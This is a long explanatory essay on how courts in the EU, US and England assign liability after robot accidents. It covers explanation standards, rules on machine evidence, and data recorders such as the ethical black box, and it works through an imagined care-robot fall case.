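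The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 European Parliament debate in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with software agents, which are not robots, have intensified that debate. For now, someone harmed by an owner's or user's carelessness with a robot gets none of the help she would get in a claim against its manufacturer.

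### Proving a defect in the United States

American law also has strict product liability, which *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses as an example of law that doesn't need explanations. Someone injured by a poor design can recover damages without asking how the manufacturer chose it. The purpose is to put the burden of testing on companies, which have the resources for it, rather than on their customers.

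The claimant doesn't have to show why people at the company chose the design, but the machine's behaviour still matters. She must show that the design was defective, and many states also require her to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If a delivery robot knocks a man down at a kerb, his lawyers can't say which alternative would have prevented the accident until they know what went wrong. A better camera would help if the robot had failed to detect him, but not if it had detected him and expected him to keep walking. If he sues for negligence, he must also show what a careful company would have done differently.

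Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence that something went wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that suddenly veers off the road with no traffic or obstacle in sight. Anyone could reasonably infer an error. American courts often let a jury infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the other likely causes have been ruled out. But they have no general equivalent of the EU's presumption for claimants who can't prove their case because of technical complexity. American claimants may need that presumption less, because they have wide powers to obtain documents and question a company's engineers before trial. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that courts can draw inferences against a party that could have supplied information but didn't, and that the law sometimes imposes liability for unreasonable record-keeping.

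### Rose's claim in Germany and in England

Suppose that Rose lives in Germany, that her robot reached the market in 2027, and that the wait on the kitchen floor made her injuries worse. The robot did not cause her fall, so she claims only for the extra harm. The court must consider the needs of the people the robot is intended for, and the effect of other products it works with, such as the hub. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. Frail people who buy a robot sold with the promise that it will call for help are probably entitled to expect more than one unreliable wireless link, though the manufacturer might object that a robot that fetches drinks is not an alarm.

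To get this far, Rose needs the record of dropped connections and some knowledge of the design, but she doesn't need the robot to state its reasons. If the manufacturer withheld the record, the court would presume the defect. A failed alarm typically leads to a long wait for help, so she could also expect the court to presume causation.

The manufacturer's best reply is that disinfectant may have ruined the sensors. The log has no entry for the fall, which suggests that the robot never detected it, and in that case a second link would have had no alarm to send. But a manufacturer of care robots should expect people to clean them with disinfectant. If ordinary cleaning ruins the sensors, they are probably defective too, and the same company is liable for both defects. It cannot pay less because the cleaner contributed, since the Directive does not allow an outsider's conduct to reduce what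 the injured person receives. Rose's own fault can reduce it, but her bracelet would not have helped, because it would have sent its signal through the same dead hub. The robot did ask aloud for help with the connection, but according to the recitals, warnings cannot make a defective product safe. Rose would therefore probably win even if nobody established which failure stopped the alarm.

In England she could still bring a strict liability claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but without the new presumptions. A claim against the retirement complex for damaging the sensors would have to rest on negligence or on its contract with her. Suppose she sues both in negligence. The complex argues that the lost connection would have blocked the alarm even if the sensors had been perfect. The manufacturer argues that the ruined sensors would have missed the fall even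 if there had been a second link. If both are right, neither party's carelessness made a difference on its own, so neither is liable under the usual test of causation. English judges accept that this test can give the wrong result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, but they have no simple formula for such cases.

Whether both are right depends on whether the damaged sensors could still have detected a woman lying on the floor, which somebody would have to test. Rose would also have to prove what each party knew or should have known. The robot had reported the failing connection to her and apparently to nobody else, so the complex may not have known about it. Under a fault regime, she therefore has to investigate matters that she could largely ignore in the German case.

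### What remains to be settled after the victim is paid

Strict liability often hands the question of why to somebody else. If several companies are liable for the same damage under the Directive, Rose can collect all of it from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others under national law. Suppose a separate firm made the hub. To recover anything, the robot's manufacturer would have to show that the hub was defective, while the hub's maker would no doubt say that the robot had used it badly. They can't divide the loss fairly without knowing which part failed. (They may have divided it in advance by contract. The Directive lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not pursue it.)

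The insurer of a German keeper faces the same difficulty. It pays the pedestrian without knowing why the car failed to brake, but needs evidence of a defect to recover the money from the carmaker. This is better than making the pedestrian find out why, because insurers and carmakers can afford engineers and are used to disputing claims with each other. But the precondition argument keeps some force, because if nobody can work out what the machine did, the final loss may stay with whichever company happened to pay first.

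Even under strict liability, a victim's own conduct can make an explanation necessary. German and British law both allow a court to reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. If she stepped into the road without looking, the court has to weigh her mistake against the car's part in the accident, and it can't do so properly without knowing whether the car had time to stop. The same applies when a carmaker accuses a passenger of ignoring a demand to take over.

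The EU's presumptions apply to compensation claims, and a prosecutor cannot use them to convict an engineer. The prosecutor must prove that a particular person or company committed an offence, which for most serious crimes means proving a guilty state of mind or gross carelessness. An account of how the robot failed could show which decision to examine, such as the release of software after a failed braking test, but the prosecutor would still need evidence of who knew about the test. The British Act avoids part of this problem by making it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, since that can be proved from the company's own conduct.

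### Statistics and proofs in place of reasons

Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer two other ways to hold a system to account. One is a theoretical guarantee, meaning a proof that the system always behaves in a certain way. People trust encryption because of such proofs, without needing explanations from the program. They call guarantees the gold standard where engineers can fully specify both the problem and the solution, but they think most situations don't allow this. A manufacturer might prove that Rose's robot will sound a siren whenever its software registers a lost connection. It could not prove that the robot will recognise every person who has fallen, because nobody can specify in advance every way a person on a kitchen floor might look to a camera.

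The other alternative to an explanation is statistical evidence. If an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, that is a reason to use it, even if it can't explain any of its landings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think statistics work best where people can define a bad outcome in advance, are prepared to wait for some to happen, and take a strict view of liability. Parts of product law fit that description quite well. The recitals to the EU's Directive would let a court find a robot defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Figures on how often a model fails could also help a claimant show that a defect was likely.

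But Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that such evidence cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. Suppose 100 residents' robots failed to call for help, and engineers know only that bad wireless design caused about 60 of the failures and careless cleaning caused about 40. Any one failure is more likely to have come from the design, so a court that relied on these figures alone in negligence cases would find against the manufacturer, rather than the owner, all 100 times. It would be wrong about 40 times, and it could identify those cases only by finding out what had happened to each robot.

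## What must an explanation contain to be of use in court?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, also set out what an explanation of a single decision would need to contain. They began with the explanations American law already requires from people who make decisions, then asked whether machines could provide them too.

### When to demand an explanation, and what to ask

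On their account, society obliges a decision-maker to explain herself only if her decision affected somebody else, knowing whether she made a mistake would be useful (for instance, because the victim could then get compensation), and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. A casino that loses to a gambler can't demand to know why he bet as he did, because the answer would change nothing. The conditions are matters of degree, so after a serious injury we may demand an explanation on fairly weak evidence of error. American courts apply similar conditions. A claimant needs an injury that a court can remedy and must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer it.

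Rose's case meets all three conditions, because the robot was supposed to call for help and didn't. The robot that bumps into a resident with its tray may not meet them, because the collision gives little reason to suspect an error.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful if it lets an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently (or two different cases came out the same). If a delivery robot knocks a man down at a kerb, his lawyers might ask whether the robot had detected him, whether it would have stopped if he had been walking more slowly, and why it had stopped for a woman at the same kerb ten minutes earlier.

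### Testing an explanation from the outside

The law doesn't require a human decision-maker to describe the signals in her neurons, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think an explanation has to trace every computation inside a machine. They would leave the AI system closed and build a separate explanation system that probes it from outside. This would protect trade secrets, and one company could specialise in explaining other companies' machines.

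The proposal rests on two technical ideas. A *local explanation* accounts for one decision rather than the system in general. The explainer varies the inputs from the case and observes which changes affect the output most. The most influential input might be missed payments for one rejected loan applicant and low income for another. *Counterfactual faithfulness* means that the explanation has to be causal. If a bank says it refused someone a loan because of his income, and the income figure turns out to be a clerical error, correcting the figure should get him the loan.

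Let *x* be the inputs in a case and *ŷ* the AI system's output. The explainer offers a rule that people can understand, and *ỹ* is the output that this rule predicts from the same inputs. The explanation is faithful if *ỹ* ≈ *ŷ* at *x* and at inputs near *x*, even if the two differ further away. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should also fit a similar patient who is slightly less frail, but it need not fit a young cancer patient.

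Suppose a robot braked when a pedestrian was 2.9 metres ahead, and the explainer's rule is "the robot brakes for anyone within three metres". An examiner could rerun the scene with the pedestrian at 2.5, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 metres. If the robot brakes only in the first two runs, the rule passes this test. If it also brakes at 3.4 metres, the rule is wrong.

This test compares outputs, so it is weaker than full faithfulness, which concerns the process that produced the action. The robot might have reacted to the pedestrian's shadow rather than to the pedestrian. If the shadow moved with the pedestrian in every run, the rule would still pass, and the examiner would find the mistake only by moving the shadow separately.

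To find out whether gender affected a loan decision, an examiner can change the applicant's gender and run the system again. If the decision changes, gender played a role. Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard that as a legally sufficient explanation if the role was improper. The company may want to know whether the training data or the algorithm was to blame, but the law doesn't require it to find out.

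That works for discrimination because using the applicant's gender is itself the wrong. But if Rose's robot missed her because its camera image was hazy, a court can't tell from the haze alone whom to blame. The haze might have come from a disinfectant that the manual prohibited, or from a cheap lens cover that clouds with age. To divide the blame among manufacturer, owner and user after a robot accident, a court often needs to know the deeper level of cause that Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the law can do without. Part of that cause may lie outside the software, so probing the software won't reveal all of it.

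They conclude that machines can usually give the kinds of explanation that the law now requires of people, though sometimes at considerable cost. For now, they would hold AI to a similar standard, so that nobody can escape scrutiny by handing a decision to a machine. They would also accept, in a small proportion of cases, the defence that a decision was too complex to explain. That exception looks risky when applied to robots. Well-tested machines tend to fail when circumstances combine in unusual ways, so the unexplained cases could include many of the accidents.

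### From loan forms to camera images

An explanation for a court must use human concepts, such as "person" or "wet floor". A loan form already has labelled boxes for income and missed payments, but a robot's camera produces millions of pixel values with no such labels. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call converting these values into human concepts a key technical challenge, because it generally requires training on many examples that people have labelled. They also concede that explanation is easiest when the relevant factors are known in advance, whereas the parties to a lawsuit usually discover which factors matter only after the event. Finally, the robot must have stored the data from each decision. A doctor who wrote nothing down can usually still give her reasons later, though her memory may be unreliable. A robot's records don't fade, but they contain only the data its designers chose to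 store.

The need to name factors in advance is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, because general-purpose AI models can now search stored footage for things that nobody thought to label, such as an overturned chair or a smear on the lens. But the search only shows what the camera captured, not how the robot's own network used it. To find out whether the chair mattered, an examiner would have to edit it out of the footage and rerun the network on the edited version.

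Edited images are easy to dispute. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a security system that recognises faces. To show that it doesn't discriminate by gender, someone would need a second face that matched the first in every respect except gender. Removing a chair from a picture is simpler, but the editor still has to invent the patch of floor behind it, and the other side's expert can argue that the robot reacted to that patch. "Near" is also harder to define for images. An income £100 higher is close to the original, but a neural network can respond very differently to two images that look identical to us. A robot's movements also change what its camera sees next, so testing what it would have done over several seconds takes more than editing one image.

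Missing data is the most serious limit because nobody can fix it afterwards. If Rose's robot kept no images from the time of her fall, no future improvement in AI will let anyone rerun its fall detector on them. Her case is also harder to examine than a loan refusal, which has a date. The robot failed to call for help the whole time she lay on the floor, and its log marks no moment of that failure, so an examiner would have to find out when she fell before choosing which inputs to test.

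These problems are milder for a modular robot, because an examiner can delete "pedestrian" from the robot's list of objects and see what the planner does. They remain for the trained detector that produced the list, and for robots controlled entirely by a single learned policy.

### Which facts answer which legal question

An explanation is useful in court only if it contains the facts a lawyer needs to prove a particular point, such as carelessness or a defect. Each point requires different facts.

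| Legal question | Facts an explanation must supply | Whom it bears on | Rose's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach:** did someone fail to take reasonable care? | What the robot did, which human decision led to it, and what a careful person would have done | The manufacturer, owner or user, whichever faces a negligence claim | The manufacturer sent every alarm through one link and addressed fault reports to Rose. The complex required weekly disinfectant. A court would need to know whether the manual warned against it. |
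| **Defect:** was the robot less safe than people may expect? | How it behaved in ordinary use, and in what conditions | The manufacturer, and the makers of components | The robot had no other way to raise the alarm when the link dropped. Ordinary cleaning may have ruined its sensors. |
| **Causation:** did the carelessness or defect make a difference? | The order of events, and what would have happened otherwise | Every party | A second link would have helped only if the damaged sensors could still detect Rose. Someone would have to test them. |
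| **Foreseeability:** could the party have anticipated this kind of harm? | Earlier failures, test results and complaints, and who received them | Mainly the manufacturer and the owner | The robot reported the bad connection aloud to Rose and apparently to nobody else. The log covers only 24 hours. |
| **Intent:** did someone mean to cause harm? | The commands and settings that people entered, and what they knew at the time | Anyone who instructed the robot or tampered with it | Nothing suggests this. If someone had switched off the alarm, a good log would show the command. |
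| **Contributory fault:** did the injured person fail to look after herself? | What she did, what the robot told her, and whether acting differently would have helped | The injured person, who is often the user | Rose forgot her bracelet, but it used the same hub. A court would want the exact words of the warnings that she didn't act on. |

The robot's software matters most for causation, where the court asks whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome. Comparing similar cases can help to prove a defect. For example, if the robot had correctly reported an earlier fall, investigators would look for what had changed since. But many of the facts in the table are about people, such as who had received earlier complaints, and an explanation of the robot's software would not provide them.

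### Rights to an explanation in EU law

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation from whoever used an automated system. The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that the material is a trade secret, it must show the material to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides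 how much she may see.

This right is close to what Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, but it would rarely help someone whom a robot has injured. It covers decisions that a machine makes from personal data without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lawyer could argue that a broken jaw is a significant effect, but a robot arm that hits a visitor has not made a decision about her in the way that a credit agency does about an applicant, and it may have registered her only as an obstacle. The GDPR's general right of access might be more useful, because she could use it to get a copy of any footage in which she appears.

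Under Article 86 of the second law, the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have significantly affected her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, with the exception of critical infrastructure. A robot usually counts as high-risk for a different reason, which is that it is machinery or another regulated product in which AI performs a safety function, and Article 86 doesn't cover those products. If Rose's robot had called an ambulance, and the ambulance service had given the call low priority on an AI system's advice, Rose could invoke the article against the service, but she couldn't invoke it over the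 robot's failure to call.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed with the main duties. People may therefore have little chance of enforcing the right before December 2027.

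Both laws were designed for decisions an organisation makes about a person from information it holds on them. The organisation knows it has made a decision and can usually find the file. After an accident, the people who deployed a robot may not know that it decided anything, and finding out may depend on half a second of sensor data.

### The robot as a witness

A court could still admit a robot's own account as evidence. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues describe a scenario much like Rose's, in which someone finds an older woman unconscious at home and her care robot behaving erratically. The robot cannot testify, because it is neither a human being nor a legal person. But a judge might accept its account as another way of presenting its stored data, and would then have to decide how reliable the account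 is.

The wording of an explanation could matter a lot. Salvini and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that says it slowed down because a pedestrian "suddenly stepped onto the crosswalk". "Suddenly" suggests the pedestrian was at fault. A log would instead show when she first appeared and when the robot braked, and a jury could judge for itself how suddenly she stepped out.

A lawyer can test a human witness by cross-examination. She could question a robot too, but its answers would be further post-hoc explanations, which may not reflect how it made the original decision. To challenge them properly, she would need an expert on that model. This is slow and expensive, and the expert may need help from the manufacturer, which may be the company her client is suing. Judges who know little about AI may also trust the robot more than a person, because they know that people lie and misremember.

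Salvini and colleagues also warn against using a device as evidence when nobody designed it for that purpose. In their example, a car monitors its driver for drowsiness, and the manufacturer might set the alarm to go off at the very first sign to reduce its own liability. After a crash, the record would make it look as if the driver had ignored a warning, when she may have been no more tired than most people on the road. A manufacturer could tune a robot's explanations in the same way, for instance by having it mention the user's mistakes first. Salvini and colleagues therefore want investigators to always be able to extract the raw data and never rely on the robot's account alone.

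People who saw the accident can also mislead a court. Accident investigators told the researchers that witnesses describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for example as shy. A flight crew would be unlikely to describe its control system in such terms, for example as aggressive. Someone who says she stepped back because the robot didn't want her there may be describing her own behaviour accurately, which is relevant to contributory fault, but her statement isn't evidence of what the robot's software was doing.

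### Expert evidence and the proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, a judge in an American federal court must find an expert's methods reliable before the jury hears her opinion. The rule also covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the program without knowing how it works. To close that gap, a committee of the federal judiciary drafted a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025.

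*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes mixed comments on machine-generated evidence. Some people saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts were already hearing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert or could rely on unbiased tests of the system.

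The committee's redraft applies to "artificial intelligence", defined broadly enough to include a robot's control software. A party offering evidence from such a system would have to show that the evidence will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the system's methods are reliable and worked reliably in this case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

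The federal rule is only a draft. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend it and decided to study it further. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the judiciary was also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. In June the parent committee, described in Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*, sent the rule back for revision. The judiciary then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs such a rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil litigation rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Utah has adopted its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules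 of Evidence* (2026).

Even if the federal rule survives, it might not cover a robot's account of its own actions, because it would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A driver who says that she braked late because she hadn't seen the cyclist is not giving expert testimony, and a lawyer could argue that the same statement from a car isn't either. A separate program that infers the cause of a crash from the car's logs is more like an expert in accident reconstruction, so the rule would probably cover it. A judge would therefore have to find out how the software works before deciding whether the rule applies.

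### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Between 1984 and 1999 the rule in criminal cases was the opposite. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act made the prosecution show that its computer was working properly, as Green describes in *Computer says guilty* (2023). After Parliament repealed the section, the Post Office used figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. A High Court judgment exposed the faults in December 2019.

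Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* puts the threshold for rebutting the presumption low, and once a challenge succeeds, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was reliable. But a challenger is unlikely to find the necessary evidence without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out.

The presumption was still in place when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking how someone could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it. An amendment, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption and required courts to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The government favoured changing the rules of criminal procedure, which would leave the presumption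 in place. One peer asked for the same change in civil cases, which would include most claims over robot accidents.

The government also wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, according to *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* from EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses. A robot's spoken account is clearly generated, but its log is harder to classify. A camera image is a recording, but the entry "no person detected" is the output of a trained network, and the robot's software calculates even its position on a map. Most of the entries that would interest a court therefore seem to count as generated evidence.

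"Working properly" is also the wrong test for learned systems. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because the criminal justice system now uses models whose outputs are only probable. A robot designed to detect 98 falls in 100 is working properly when it misses the other two, so proving that it was working properly would not prove that nobody had fallen.

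If Rose sued in England, the presumption could help either side. She would use the log to show that the connection had dropped, and the manufacturer would have to dispute its own robot's record. The manufacturer would point out that the log has no entry for the fall, and argue that the sensors had failed before the connection mattered. Rose could reply that the same log contains erroneous camera data, evidence that the robot was not working correctly. Without those visible errors, she would probably have to pay an expert to find out whether the log could be trusted.

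## What do robots record, and have the records shown who was responsible?

In the imagined case of Rose, her family and the manufacturer could argue about the robot's log only because the robot kept one. Few laws yet require home robots to do so. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that the law should require every robot to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield repeated the proposal in 2019 in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* They call the device an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical to put a robot among people without one, though the device itself makes no ethical judgements.

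### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot and must include the name and contact details of a person responsible for it. The others are timestamped records of what the robot sensed and did, which can include wheel or joint positions, touch and distance readings, battery level, Wi-Fi signal, sound clips, still images, the user's commands and the robot's replies. By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image about every ten seconds, and each command when someone gives it. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

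Those intervals may suit a slow robot, but Rose could have slipped off her chair and reached the floor between two images. A bigger weakness is that the draft requires an operational record to contain only the time and some housekeeping entries, so a manufacturer could comply and still store nothing that would help an investigator.

One of the optional fields holds a code for the robot's decision, with room for a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". This is easy to program for a robot that follows written rules, because each rule can have its own label. A learned policy has no such rules, so the space for a reason stays empty unless another program fills it with a post-hoc explanation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that the recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an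 incorrect decision", but it assumed the robot had an "ethical governor", a component that does the robot's ethical reasoning in steps that a recorder can store.

Winfield and colleagues propose that investigators read the log alongside interviews, as they did in Rose's case, and look for physical evidence to confirm what the witnesses say. The team would include independent experts on accident investigation, robot hardware and software, and how people interact with robots. It would also include a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer, both of whom work for organisations that may be to blame. The team would need the engineer because the manufacturer may be the only source of the log and the only one who fully understands it.

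Aviation copes with such conflicts partly by keeping safety investigations separate from decisions about blame. Information that investigators gather after a major air accident may be used only to improve safety, so that people can speak openly, but an injured person may then have to prove the same facts again in court. Similarly, in the United States, lawyers in a damages claim can use the factual findings of federal crash investigators but not their conclusions about the probable cause.

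### Staged accidents with volunteers

A British research project called RoboTIPS tested the recorder and the procedure by staging accidents, starting with Rose's. In April 2022, five colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts while a humanoid robot called Pepper moved around the flat. Only the man playing Rose knew the whole story. Two investigators from Oxford, who knew nothing about it, inspected the scene, read the log and questioned everyone. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, wrote that they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, although the witnesses were not always reliable. He withheld the details because the team wanted to repeat the exercise with new volunteers.

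According to RoboTIPS (2025), they did so that July with an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, who also reached the right answer. In June 2023 the project took up the case of a girl who became so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team did not act out the harm to the child, but investigators worked out from testimony and the log why the dog had misbehaved.

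*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a further case in much more detail. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and goes back to lifting without waiting for a new supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He says afterwards that the suit stopped responding, but his manager thinks he was too upset to control it.

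The recorder in the suit was meant to store 12 readings every second. Six were to cover electrical activity in the upper-arm muscles and the control signals based on it. The other six were to cover the position, torque and temperature of the suit's elbows. On the day, a real fault prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle data.

The two investigators were confident that the box fell because the suit lost power, since every reading dropped to zero at that moment. They could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counts in Paul's favour, but the fault had destroyed the muscle data that would have shown what he was trying to do. A finding against him as the user would depend heavily on that data.

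The zeros in the record could equally mean that the power was lost or that the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues call them unambiguous evidence of a power loss, yet recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to distinguish the two. The project team knew the cause because they had planned to cut the power, but a real investigator would not have known. The power loss also did not settle who was responsible. It points to the manufacturer, whose suit froze under load, but Paul had broken the safety rules by working unsupervised, and his employer had merely advised him to stop. The investigators learned what Paul and his employer had done from people, not from the recorder.

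They also found the log hard to read and wanted software that could plot it or play it back. In hindsight, they would have read it before the interviews to ask better questions, but they saw a risk in that because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

These exercises have an advantage over real investigations because somebody knows the right answer. But they were small, and the investigators were not always outsiders. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the procedure it tested. None of the published accounts involved a decision by a learned policy. Pepper followed a predefined routine, and the faults in the other two cases were a virus and a power cut.

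### Asking the recorder questions

Lars Kunze, one of the investigators in the pilot, later worked with Gunes and colleagues on making such logs easier to use. Their paper, *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, proposes software that lets an investigator question a robot's records in ordinary language. The software stores facts about the robot and its past as a knowledge graph, a network in which each link represents a relation between two things. It matches the things named in the question to things in the graph and extracts the relevant part. A neural network processes that part, and a language model turns the result into a sentence. The software also stores earlier questions, so the investigator can ask follow-ups without repeating the context.

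They illustrate this with an imaginary accident in which a robot arm injures someone. The investigator learns that the robot was doing an assembly task alone, that a person entered its workspace at 10:29, and that it detected unusual forces on its arm at 10:34. The robot had registered someone nearby and apparently carried on for those five minutes, so a lawyer would look first at the manufacturer's safety design. But the investigator learns only what happened, not why the robot carried on.

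Kunze and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee that the language model reasons correctly from the facts it is given. An investigator can therefore use the system as a search tool and check each answer against the log. The ethical black box also has a technical problem if the robot itself reads the recorder to answer questions, because the data then no longer flows in only one direction, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues point out in a footnote to their draft. It is safer to have separate software search a copy of the record.

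### What people expect a car to remember

In the "Molly problem", an empty self-driving car hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees the collision. The Technical University of Munich and ADA Innovation Lab, a British company, devised the case as an alternative to trolley problems, which are about whom a car should sacrifice. In a survey through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, they asked the public what should happen after the collision.

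Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU group behind the survey, presented the results in March 2022 (Balcombe, 2022). Of the respondents, 73% expected software that could not recall such a collision to be banned from driving, 12% did not, and 15% were unsure. Almost all (97%) expected the car to be aware of the collision, and 94% expected it to stop. Most also wanted it to recall whether it had detected Molly (96%) and when it had recognised her as human (90%), and 88% wanted similar recall for near misses.

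The sample was 296 people aged 18 to 73, according to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* invited anyone online to take part and called the results preliminary. People who choose to answer a survey about self-driving cars probably aren't typical, so the 73% is weak evidence of what the public wants. It's also easy to favour a ban when the question doesn't mention cost. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) summarises a related study in which people cared strongly about how a car behaves after a crash but were noticeably less willing to pay for the equipment.

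The survey asked about times, places, speeds, detections and actions, all of which a good log could supply, although Balcombe presented the answers as a demand for explainable AI. Molly's parents could learn a lot from a log that showed when the car recognised her as human and when it braked, even if the log didn't give the car's reasons. According to the ITU report, the car might not keep this data if it fails to detect that it has hit someone.

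### What the rules require

Governments have started to require such records, starting with cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation on automated driving that requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185 and shows that it covers everything from passenger cars to heavy lorries. The service also describes an amendment to the draft that requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

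Estimates differ on when this regulation will take effect. UN News expected it within about a month, whereas CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). CLEPA's estimate is more plausible because the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026, and the treaty normally gives them six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The United States, China and Canada supported the regulation but don't belong to that treaty, so they would have to adopt similar rules themselves.

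| Rule | Start date | What the machine must record | Does the record show why it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Regulation 157**, automated lane keeping | January 2021 | When the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre | No |
| **UN Regulation 185**, automated driving in general | Adopted June 2026, probably in force from early 2027 | Safety-relevant data, including images around a crash if the final text keeps the amendment | Mostly what happened, though images help |
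| **China's GB 44497-2024**, automated driving | January 2026 | The system's status, the driver's actions and the surroundings | Mostly what happened |
| **EU AI Act, Article 12**, high-risk AI | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Not required |
| **EU Machinery Regulation** | 20 January 2027 | For machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the safety-related decisions of their software | Partly |
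| **IEEE 7001**, a transparency standard from an engineers' association | Published in 2022, voluntary | Depends on the level of transparency that the developer chooses | At the higher levels |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring robots to record their reasons, and it's the law most likely to cover a factory or service robot. But it doesn't define the "decision-making process" that the machine must record, and a manufacturer might argue that the requirement doesn't apply to a control policy frozen before sale, because the policy no longer evolves. The manufacturer must keep the data for only a year, and solely to prove compliance if a national authority asks. The regulation therefore gives a person injured by the machine no right to see the data.

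### Tempe, 2018

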